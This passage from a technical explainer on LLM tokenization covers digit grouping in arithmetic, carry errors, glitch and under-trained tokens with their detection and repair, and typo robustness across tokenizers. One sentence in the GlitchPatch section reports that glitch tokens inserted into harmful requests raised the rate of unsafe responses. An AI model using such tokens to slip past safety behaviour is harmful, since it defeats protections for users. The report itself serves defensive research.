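With an openly available model, researchers don't need commas to control how digits are grouped, because they can feed it any token sequence. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, including the worked sum above. The model solved 36.5% of them when the digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 70.2% when they were grouped from the right.

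The text was identical in both conditions, so the gain of almost 34 points comes from tokenization alone. It is much larger than the 2.5 points that the same model gained when the space before a multiple-choice answer moved from one token to another. The model had trained on digits grouped from the left but did far better with the unfamiliar grouping, so familiarity evidently matters less here than how well the split suits the task.

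The better grouping probably helps the model read the problem more than write the answer. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, models generally answered in their usual tokens regardless of how the prompt was split. If Llama did so here, it wrote its answers in left-hand groups, which mostly didn't line up with the groups in the problem. Alignment would then be unlikely to explain the gain. More likely, the model did better because each token in the problem had a fixed place value. GPT-3.5 behaved differently when the digits were grouped with separators, which are part of the text. When Singh and Strouse gave it a problem in right-hand groups and a single example with its answer in left-hand groups, it used the example's answer grouping only 13.3% of the time and otherwise tended to keep the right-hand groups.

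### The size of the groups

Splitting numbers into single digits avoids misaligned groups. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens gave consistently better arithmetic than larger tokens. One possible reason is alignment. Another is that a model that writes three digits in one token has to work out all three at once, and there are a million pairs of three-digit groups to add, compared with a hundred pairs of single digits.

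Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the difficulty comes from reading large tokens or from writing them. They trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers. Each number was either one token or three, and they varied this separately for the problem and the answer. In the main experiment, they wrote all numbers backwards, units first, so that carries moved in the direction of writing. The table gives the average accuracy of the best four or five saved versions of each model. The averages for the usual digit order are calculated from the individual scores.

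| Tokens in the problem | Tokens in the answer | Accuracy, digits reversed (%) | Accuracy, usual order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100 | 100 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6 | 100 |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 | 95.7 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 | 89.9 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that how the answer is split into tokens matters, while how the problem is split makes little difference. They attribute this to the feedback a model gets in training. If the model writes 578 as one token and gets it wrong, it gets no feedback on which digit was wrong. If it writes each digit as a separate token, it gets feedback on each one.

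The conclusion rests mainly on how quickly and reliably the models learned under one group of training settings. But among the best versions, models that wrote whole numbers did clearly better when they read single digits, so the tokens in the problem also had an effect. The experiment also couldn't produce misaligned groups, because no number was longer than one group. It therefore doesn't contradict Singh and Strouse, who found that having GPT-3.5 write only its answer with digits grouped from the right helped less than having it also restate the problem that way.

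Tokens that hold many digits may be harder to learn. *Convergent Evolution* compared two tokenizers on the addition of six-digit numbers. One split the numbers into groups of three digits, and the other kept most of them whole. The embeddings contained useful information about the numbers, such as the last digit and whether the number was even, when the tokenizer used groups of three, but none of this when it kept numbers whole.

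Groups of three digits can work well when each number fits in one group. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gets about 99% of sums right when both numbers and the answer are single tokens. So the low score on ten-digit problems doesn't mean that the model can't add two single-token numbers.

### Where the effect vanishes or reverses

Not every task with numbers depends on the grouping. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), a model trained to find a minimum or maximum was right 99.7% of the time with ordinary subword tokens and 100% with single digits. Comparing numbers involves no carries, so the grouping has fewer ways to cause errors. But both scores are nearly perfect, and a harder version of the task might still reveal a difference.

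Single-digit tokens can also make a model less accurate if it was trained on larger groups of digits. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes an exact calculating circuit built into a Granite model, whose training text had numbers in tokens of one to three digits. The model solved 42 of 60 school maths problems when the circuit wrote its results in the usual larger tokens, but 22 when it wrote them as single digits. In 18 of the 19 problems that the model got wrong because of the single digits, the circuit had calculated correctly and the model then misused the result. For example, it copied 64 as 6.4 and turned 1245 into 1.2.4.5. The researchers attribute these errors to Granite having mostly seen separate digits in decimals and software version numbers.

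*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) describes a similar problem with a calculator module added to Llama 3.1 8B. The module has a fixed slot for each digit. Dietz and Klakow first lined numbers up from the right, as on paper, which caused significant problems. Lining them up from the left solved these problems because Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left.

These results are consistent with the gain from right-hand groups in Llama. In both cases the researchers connected a new component to a finished model, and the component worked best when it matched the tokens the model had been trained on. The best grouping for training a model is a separate question. Singh and Strouse point out that answering it properly would require training the same model on the same data with different number tokens. They add that a fair comparison is hard because larger groups fit more text into the same number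 of tokens.

### Errors that remain with single digits

Some arithmetic errors occur however the digits are grouped. A model writes the leading digits of an answer first, but a carry from the last digits can change them. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 1 + 2 plus a possible carry. The middle digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens therefore can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

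*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which split numbers into single digits. The models mostly got the first digit of the sum right when the middle digits determined the carry, but often got it wrong when those digits added up to 9.

The researchers calculate that a model looking one digit ahead should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, whereas for random digits 9 is the most common sum and occurs a tenth of the time. Guessing whenever the sum is 9 would therefore give about 95% accuracy. Most of the measured scores are higher, which suggests that the models do somewhat better than guess. The concentration of errors is stronger evidence of one-digit lookahead than the match between calculated and measured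 accuracy.

Llama 3 8B has the same weakness at the boundary between its three-digit tokens. In the test sum 111382 + 111634 = 223016, all three numbers have six digits, so grouping from the left and from the right gives the same tokens, and misalignment can't be the cause. To write 223 rather than 222 as the first token of the answer, the model has to predict a carry that starts two digits past the end of that token. Accuracy on the token's last digit fell sharply in such sums.

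This also fits the errors that GPT-3.5 made with commas in place. It missed 25 of 1,300 problems, and in 24 of them a digit at the end of a token was off by one, as it would be after a missed carry. Larger groups may have an advantage here, since a ten-digit number has nine boundaries between single digits but only three between groups of three.

With more numbers to add, the possible carries grow, and all three open models did much worse. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a related limit for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its internal values with only a few bits, the size it needs to add many numbers or to multiply grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. The proof covers tokens of any fixed number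 of digits, grouped from the right, so changing the group size doesn't remove the limit, although storing the internal values more precisely does. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with the length of the problem and doesn't predict errors on a particular sum.

### Working in steps and using a calculator

A model can correct the grouping by rewriting the problem before it answers. In one of Singh and Strouse's experiments, GPT-3.5 received a problem without commas, and examples in the prompt led it to copy the problem out with commas before answering. It then did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start. Without such examples, the model didn't regroup the digits before answering, though it could.

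Working in steps can also help with carries, because a model that writes down intermediate results no longer has to account for every carry when it produces the first digits. The steps use extra tokens and don't prevent every error. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a solution to a word problem in which the model correctly works out that 10 / 2 = 5 but gives 6 as its final answer, an error unrelated to digit grouping because the numbers are so small.

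A calculator removes calculation errors from both grouping and carries. Dietz and Klakow's built-in module scored 98% to 99% on a benchmark of the four basic operations with numbers of up to five digits, without any written steps. The model still has to pass the right numbers to the calculator and use the result correctly. The Granite experiment shows that grouping can interfere even then. An external calculator should avoid that particular failure because it returns its result as text, which the tokenizer splits the same way it split the model's training text.

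## Tokens the model barely learned

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp", mentioned in the first section, is number 43453 in GPT-2's vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found it by accident while clustering the embeddings of GPT tokens. They looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member, but kept getting the same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, these strings were among the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings.

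ChatGPT could not repeat these tokens. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it wrote "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it wrote "182". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave evasive answers such as "I can't hear you", spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. Its answers to " guiActiveUn" included "You are a banana." According to tweets archived as *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute" to " SolidGoldMagikarp", while text-davinci-002 answered "disperse".

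To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT failed on 374 of those. About 133 of those 374 produced truly strange behaviour. The other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website".

" SolidGoldMagikarp" appears to be a Reddit username based on Magikarp, a Pokémon. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the strange strings came from Reddit threads, the back-end systems of online shops and game log files. Such text could have been used to build the vocabulary but left out of the more carefully selected training text. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT.

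### How an entry misses its training

Later work supports this explanation. BPE can add a token to the vocabulary even if it occurs in only one document. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) could trace some of these tokens to their source in StarCoder2, because the code model's developers published the text used to train its tokenizer. Several long tokens came from a single document showing how long a Java variable name can be. Others came from one file of solutions to a word game.

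BPE also leaves fragments behind, because it keeps the parts of a merge as separate entries. In the toy corpus from the first section, a fifth merge would join ␣l and ed into ␣led. Every word that starts with ␣l would then be a single token, either ␣low or ␣led. The entry for ␣l would stay in the vocabulary, but a model trained on this corpus would never receive it. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" (number 42089) is left over from " TheNitromeFan" (42090).

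If the mismatch between the two bodies of text causes bad tokens, the same tokenizer should have more of them in models trained on other data. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of the models below, and their counts fit this prediction.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
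| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the dataset they trained the model on. OLMo reused the tokenizer but was trained on different data. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" met Land and Bartolo's criterion in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

If a token never occurs in the training text, its input embedding keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a common technique that slightly reduces a model's weights at every step.

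A tiny edit can bring such a token into a prompt. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. With a space between "The" and "Nitrome", the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model wrote about curry.

### Under-trained, unreachable, incomplete or glitchy

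Researchers use several overlapping categories for problem tokens, and their counts depend heavily on which one they mean.

| Category | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-trained token | It occurred rarely or never in the training text | " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J |
| Unreachable token | Encoding its text gives other tokens | Over 1,400 emoji in the Command R models |
| Incomplete character | Its bytes include only part of a character | Two of the three bytes of a Chinese character |
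| Glitch token | The model fails a simple task with it | "doesn" in Vicuna 13B |

An unreachable token t fails the round-trip test from the first section, τ(κ(t)) = t. Such tokens usually result from configuration errors or from developers adding tokens by hand. Ordinary input can't produce them, so they waste vocabulary space but don't make a model sensitive to edits.

Some tokens contain incomplete characters. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, uses one byte for an English letter but two to four for most other characters, and a byte-level BPE tokenizer can merge some of a character's bytes without the rest. Many of these tokens are well trained because they occur whenever the tokenizer builds a rare character from parts. But 13 of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so any tokens for them remain untrained.

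Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state its length, whatever the cause. Their glitches include many tokens that must have appeared often in training. Vicuna, a model based on Llama, spelled "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". Llama 2 13B repeated the common German word "wurden" as "werden". Models often have trouble with the letters inside ordinary tokens, so failing to spell a token or state its length is weak evidence that the model lacked training on it.

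### Finding them

Testing every token with prompts is slow, so most methods first narrow the search. Land and Bartolo do it in three steps:

1. Remove unreachable tokens and incomplete characters, which don't suit automatic prompts.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by a score calculated from the embeddings.
3. Take the most suspicious 2% and ask the model to repeat each one, using prompts that make repetition very likely for a normal token. A token is confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

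How the score is calculated depends on the model's design. Most models use separate embedding tables for reading and predicting tokens. For these models, the score is the length of the token's input vector, which is close to zero for an untrained token if weight decay has shrunk it.

Other models use one table for both purposes, and prediction changes every vector at every step. Training lowers the predicted probability of all tokens except the correct one, which pushes tokens that are never correct in a shared direction. Land and Bartolo estimate this direction by averaging the vectors of tokens known to be unused, and call the average u. The score for a token with vector e is then its cosine distance from u:

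score = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

A score near 0 means that the token's vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

The training data for OLMo v1.7 is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the scores with how often each token occurred in it. The two were strongly correlated at all frequencies. When they ran the repetition test on the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 2% with the most suspicious scores. There were no false positives among the lowest scores. In the models they tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary.

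Glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, and Li and colleagues' GlitchHunter uses this to find them. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It then tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster, keeps only the clusters where it finds glitch tokens, and divides those again. It stops when a round removes nothing.

Across eight models, 99.4% of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens by Li and colleagues' definition, but it found only 63.2% of all glitch tokens. A search took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with roughly 4 to 11 hours for testing every token.

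Two other tools use more than the positions of the embeddings. GlitchProber (2024) uses the model's internal activations to detect glitch tokens and correct their effects. GlitchMiner, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, searches for tokens that a model can't repeat. It uses gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input vector would affect the output, to move towards likely failures without trying every token.

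### Repairing them by splitting

If a token's embedding is useless, a tokenizer could split the token into pieces with better-trained embeddings. The obvious way is to delete the merge that creates the token. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same three tasks as Li and colleagues to define glitch tokens. Deleting the merges repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens, but 9.7% of the normal tokens began to fail, so the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

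The damage occurs because longer tokens depend on the same merges. In Qwen3.8, a model released in 2026, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer has to build it before it can build "Infrastructure". Deleting the merge that produces "rastructure" therefore also breaks "Infrastructure" into three pieces.

Tang and colleagues' own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the merges alone. It encodes the text as usual, then looks up each token in a prepared table and replaces known glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same string. This gives the model a non-canonical tokenization, which most models can read fairly well. To prepare the table, the program handles each glitch token as follows:

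1. It finds ways to spell the token's text using only normal tokens.
2. It ranks them by how often the pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail in short tests, and keeps the best eight.
3. It discards any that fail one of three basic checks and scores the rest on 12 prompts.
4. It tests the winner on four new prompts and adds it to the table only if it passes them all.

The score rewards repairs and penalizes new errors and extra length. With the default settings it is

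U = F/12 − 2 × R/P − 0.02 × A/8,

where F is the number of failed prompts that the replacement fixes, R the number of passed prompts that it breaks, P the number that the original token passed, and A the number of added tokens. The score must exceed 0.05.

Suppose the original token passes 4 of the 12 prompts. A replacement with three pieces fixes 6 of the failures but breaks one of the successes. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005. The program rejects it, even though it passes 9 prompts instead of 4, because the score heavily penalizes breaking a prompt that already passes.

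Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three methods that intervene inside the model. The figures are averages over ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired (%) | Normal tokens that began to fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations during use | 24.6 | 0.024 |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4 | 0.012 |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.7 | 0.046 |
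| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.1 | 0 |

The zero follows from the design, because the table contains no normal tokens. The method cannot handle glitch tokens that have no alternative spelling in normal tokens, for example because they are single bytes. These make up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8.

The improvement doesn't prove that all the repaired tokens were under-trained, since splitting a well-trained token can also make its letters easier to count. But the repair rate was 82.2% for tokens that the model had failed to repeat, so help with spelling and counting is not the main reason for the improvement. The result also depends heavily on how the tokens are split. Undoing the last merge for glitch tokens alone repaired only 38 to 44% in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it.

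GlitchPatch also helped with tasks it had not used to choose the pieces. The researchers sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and put them into questions about named things, sentences to copy and programs to complete. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. In another test, the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, and GlitchPatch reduced the share of unsafe responses from 23.4% to 6.1%.

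Developers can avoid much of this work by building the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data. Land and Bartolo also recommend checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the main training. Training on varied tokenizations, as in BPE-dropout, might help because leftover fragments would then appear in training, but Land and Bartolo know of no direct comparison on leading models.

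### Models from 2025 and 2026

Glitch tokens are still common in recent open models, at least by the broad definition. In Tang and colleagues' tests, 11.9% of Qwen3.8 27B's vocabulary and 13.8% of Gemma 4 31B's failed at least one of the three tasks. The failure rates on repetition alone work out to 6.8% and 8.3%.

These rates are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1%, but the studies used different tests, so the gap doesn't show that the problem has grown. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues found 11,733 tokens that the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, failed to repeat. Their test requires an exact copy, so it may count an answer as wrong when the model only drops a leading space. Land and Bartolo count a token only if the model almost never produces it.

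Outsiders can't inspect the embeddings of closed models, so they have to test tokens with prompts. Land and Bartolo found that every pre-GPT-4o OpenAI model they tried mishandled many tokens already known to be under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with its own problem tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Several candidate tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models.

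The evidence for newer closed models is thin. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing online posts. The post about Claude, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes strange responses to the unfinished prompt "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author thinks that Claude was filling in the missing text, which can happen without a faulty token. The source for GPT-6 is a bug report about endless repetition, which can have other causes. The GPT-5 source is a post about gpt-oss, a different OpenAI model.

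### How often they matter

Estimates of how often glitch tokens appear in ordinary text vary widely. Li and colleagues encoded three large collections of instructions and chatbot conversations for seven models. Glitch tokens made up 0.9% to 6.7% of all tokens, depending on the model and the collection. But Tang and colleagues examined 3,164 benchmark questions in ten models and found that only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token.

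These results are hard to reconcile. If 2% of tokens were glitch tokens scattered at random, a 100-token question would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues' lists for older models include very common tokens such as "doesn", which newer models handle correctly.

Truly under-trained tokens should be rarer in ordinary input than either estimate suggests, because ordinary input resembles the training text that lacked them. The forum post *glitch token catalog* ranks GPT-2's tokens by how rarely they occur in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. It reports that most of the rarest tokens tested behave as glitch tokens, and that most known glitch tokens are rare in OpenWebText.

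Tang and colleagues' benchmark results give a rough upper limit on how much glitch tokens lower accuracy. Across the ten models, GlitchPatch altered the tokens in 489 of 31,640 question runs. It corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong, so about one result in 4,500 changed. Before the repair, the models had answered about a third of the 489 incorrectly. Even if glitch tokens had caused all those errors, correcting them would have raised overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point. By comparison, the choice of separator between examples moved some models' scores by 16 points or more.

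Glitch tokens appeared in 7.6% of the programming problems but only 0.6% of the school maths problems. They matter more when the task depends on the token itself. In the tests with names, copying and code, the unrepaired models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the sampled glitch tokens.

Misspelled input could be another exception. A leftover fragment normally appears only inside a longer token, but a typo can stop the tokenizer from building that token. With the fifth merge added to the toy vocabulary, ␣led is a single well-trained token, but the typo ␣lde becomes ␣l, d, e, so the model receives the untrained ␣l. None of these studies measured how often this happens, and the half-point estimate doesn't cover such errors because it comes from benchmark questions in their original wording.

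## Models that differ only in their tokenizer

A typing error changes both the text and the tokens it is split into. Comparing models that differ only in their tokenizer can help separate these two effects, but released models don't come in such pairs.

*Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested released models from the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families on benchmark questions with typing errors. Larger models were more robust, but even the best had trouble, and changes to single characters did more harm than changes to whole subwords. These comparisons can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Llama 3 8B and 70B share a tokenizer, so any difference between them must have another cause. Llama 3 and Mistral have different tokenizers, but their developers also used different training data and procedures. However, Chai and colleagues found that BPE-dropout reduced the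 problem, which suggests that tokenization contributes to it.

### Fourteen models with the same training

For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with about a billion parameters each, not counting the embeddings. Thirteen use the tokenizer of a well-known released model, and one uses a standalone tokenizer called TokenMonster. The names below identify the models by their tokenizers, so "ByT5" means a standard Llama-style model that reads single bytes, as the original ByT5 does.

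All fourteen models trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, with the documents in the same order. They started from the same random values. For the embeddings, the researchers combined all the vocabularies into one list and drew one starting vector for each entry, so two models whose tokenizers both contain "ing" began with the same vector for it.

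The test starts from 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", each with four possible answers. The researchers chose questions that most of the models could answer. Native speakers translated them and made edited versions with changes that occur in real use, such as typing errors, missing accents or letters from the wrong keyboard. Two smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. In total there are 4,941 questions. For each type of edit, the result is the relative drop in accuracy:

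drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on edited questions) / accuracy on original questions.

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25.

### How a small error changes the tokens

In one Turkish question, a misplaced space turns "gün sayısı" (number of days) into "güns ayısı". The table shows how three tokenizers split this phrase and an English word with two letters swapped.

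| Tokenizer | gün sayısı | güns ayısı | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | gün, sayısı | gü, ns, ay, ısı | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| mBERT | gün, sayısı | gün, s, ay, ısı | doctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 | 13 bytes | the same 13 bytes, two of them swapped | 6 bytes | the same 6 bytes, two of them swapped |

The error replaces every token that Llama's tokenizer produces for the Turkish phrase. One of the new tokens, "ay", is also the Turkish word for "month", which is unhelpful because the question is about days. When the text is split into bytes instead, the sequence changes only as much as the text does.

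TokSuite also includes edits that cause wrong answers without splitting a word into more tokens. Replacing "week" with "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly, although both words are single tokens.

An error can produce better pieces than the correct spelling. The Turkish word "saatteki" contains "saat" (hour), but the BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenizers split it into "sa", "atte" and "ki". They split the misspelling "saatdeki" into "saat", "de" and "ki", which keeps the word for "hour" whole. Yet on Turkish grammatical errors of this kind, the models with these tokenizers had drops of 0.21 and 0.29, compared with an average of 0.13. This is only one word from the category, but it suggests that the split alone is not enough to judge how much damage an error does.

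### Results by tokenizer

The table shows eight of the fourteen models. The average drop weights eleven categories of edits equally. "Noise" includes typing errors, scanning errors and missing spaces, and "Unicode styling" means text in decorative characters, such as circled or double-struck letters.

| Tokenizer | Training text (GB) | Accuracy on original questions (%) | Average drop | English noise | Noise in other languages | Unicode styling |
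|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 216 | 76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| ByT5 | 100 | 80 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| XGLM | 477 | 86 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Comma | 279 | 84 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 467 | 85 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 | 452 | 87 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 | 411 | 88 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Tekken | 437 | 85 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
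| Mean of all fourteen | 372 | 84 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Unicode styling causes the largest drops and gives the clearest evidence that tokenizer design matters. XGLM's tokenizer first applies NFKC, a standard normalization that replaces many styled characters with plain ones, so a circled P reaches the model as an ordinary P. This explains why XGLM's drop is 0.11 when every other model's is at least 0.51. The disadvantage is that XGLM can't tell a superscript 2 from an ordinary 2, or write a superscript 2. Without this category, XGLM's average drop would be 0.23, the same as Llama 3.2's and Qwen 3's, so normalization accounts for its good position in the table.

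The byte tokenizer handled only some kinds of errors better than average, although it should have a large advantage if typing errors cause trouble mainly by breaking up words. It had the smallest drop for English spelling and grammar mistakes (0.04, compared with an average of 0.11) and also did well on Turkish keyboard errors (0.13 compared with 0.24). But it was about average on English noise as a whole, and slightly worse than average on English typing errors alone (0.17 compared with 0.15).

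That comparison puts the byte model at somewhat of a disadvantage. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, but a token in Llama's vocabulary covers several bytes, so the byte model trained on less than a quarter as much text as the Llama model. It might have done better with more text, but that would have taken far more computation.

### Why TokenMonster had the smallest drop

TokenMonster's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English text, yet it had the smallest average drop on a mostly non-English test. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this is because it represents words more consistently than other tokenizers do. It stores "hello" once, in lower case, and represents the capital and the space separately, whereas Gemma 2's vocabulary has duplicate entries for the word's different forms. TokenMonster also looks ahead before splitting text, instead of always taking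 the locally best piece, and its design limits how many token sequences can represent the same word.

The results for capital letters fit this explanation. When the questions were capitalized, TokenMonster's accuracy rose slightly (a drop of −0.03), while the average drop was 0.14 and XGLM's was 0.32. But Llama 3.2, which has separate entries for capitalized words, dropped by only 0.05. The evidence of a benefit is weaker for spacing errors. TokenMonster's drop was 0.13 when English text was missing spaces, compared with an average of 0.17, and 0.66 when extra spaces separated the letters, compared with an average of 0.64.

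TokenMonster's largest advantages were in scientific notation and in languages other than English, where shared English entries can't help much. Two other features may matter there. First, TokenMonster separates an accented letter into the plain letter and the accent, so Turkish typed on an English keyboard, with "s" for "ş", should keep more of its usual tokens. On such text, the TokenMonster model's accuracy rose by 4%, while the models' average fell by 16%. Second, because TokenMonster's vocabulary is English, it splits Farsi and Chinese almost into bytes. It uses 7.74 tokens for an average Farsi word, compared with 7.72 for the byte-level ByT5.

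The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the fourteen tokenizers differ in many ways at once. Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge this and call their own explanation speculative. A better test of shared entries would give edited questions to models like Land and Meister's, whose tokenizers differ only in how they mark word boundaries and capitals.

TokenMonster's lead also looks smaller in terms of correct answers, because it had the lowest accuracy on the original questions. Multiplying each model's original accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on edited questions, which is about 63% for TokenMonster, 62% for Tekken, 64% for Llama 3.2 and 67% for XGLM. Someone who expects a lot of messy input would therefore gain little by choosing TokenMonster over Llama's tokenizer.

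A further experiment shows that the relative drop can be misleading. The researchers applied Phan and colleagues' exact byte-level calculation to the Gemma 2 model without retraining it. The average relative drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, as low as TokenMonster's. But accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%, so by the same rough estimate, accuracy on the edited questions also fell, from 64% to 54%.

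### Is tokenizer design the dominant factor?

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design is the main influence on this kind of robustness, ahead of model size, training time and data. Several of their additional experiments can be used to check this, because they keep the tokenizer fixed and change something else.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer (fourteen) | Architecture, number of training tokens, starting values | 0.17 to 0.27 |
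| Tokenizer (thirteen, without TokenMonster) | Architecture, number of training tokens, starting values | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Random starting values (three sets) | Llama 3.2 tokenizer, data | 0.24 to 0.27 |
| Model size (300 million, 1 billion, 7 billion) | Llama 3.2 tokenizer | 0.26, 0.26, 0.22 |
| Tokenizer (four), with equal text | Architecture, training text | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| TokSuite model or released Qwen3 8B base model | Qwen 3 tokenizer | 0.26 or 0.11 |
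| TokSuite model or released Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 tokenizer | 0.26 or 0.13 |

Model size had little effect on the average drop, but larger models coped clearly better with noise, meaning typing errors and similar mistakes. As the Llama model grew from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, its drop on English noise fell from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.09. Across all fourteen tokenizers, the same figure ranged only from 0.10 to 0.19, so size mattered about as much as the choice of tokenizer for noise.

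The differences between most tokenizers are also hard to distinguish from chance. Three Llama models that differed only in their random starting values had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. The average drops for thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers fall in a range less than twice as wide as that, and only TokenMonster is clearly outside it.

Giving the models equal amounts of text narrows the differences further. The researchers retrained four of them on the same documents, which took 170 billion tokens with the Comma tokenizer and 105 billion with Llama's. With equal tokens, Comma had the smallest average drop, at 0.22, and the other three each had 0.26. With equal text, Llama had the smallest (0.23), followed by Gemma and Comma (0.24) and Qwen (0.25). Because the order changed, the similar averages are better evidence that these four tokenizers hardly differ in robustness than for the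 paper's conclusion that robustness depends mainly on the tokenizer. The researchers did not retrain TokenMonster or ByT5 this way.

The released models are the strongest evidence against the conclusion. Qwen3 8B has the same tokenizer as TokSuite's Qwen model and nearly the same accuracy on the original questions (87% and 88%), but less than half the average drop. Altıntaş and colleagues call the improvement in released models modest, yet this gap of 0.15 is larger than the gap between the best and the worst tokenizer in the main experiment. On English noise, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose slightly (a drop of −0.03), while the TokSuite model's drop was 0.16. A model can therefore lose most of its sensitivity to English typing errors without changing its tokenizer, though the two models differ in size, data and training time, and the comparison doesn't show which of those helped.

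Qwen3 8B still had a drop of 0.30 with Unicode styling and 0.32 with added accents and vowel marks in languages other than English. TokSuite therefore supports the narrower claim that tokenizer design matters a great deal for particular kinds of edits, especially those that a tokenizer can undo by normalizing the text.

Much of the sensitivity is common to all the tokenizers. Even TokenMonster's drop was about 70% of the average, and the drop for the byte tokenizer, which has no learned subwords to break, was about 90%. Part of this shared loss may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept questions that most of the models answered correctly, so even a harmless rewording was more likely to lower the scores than to raise them. Replacing an English phrase with an equivalent one produced an average drop of 0.08, about half the drop from typing errors.

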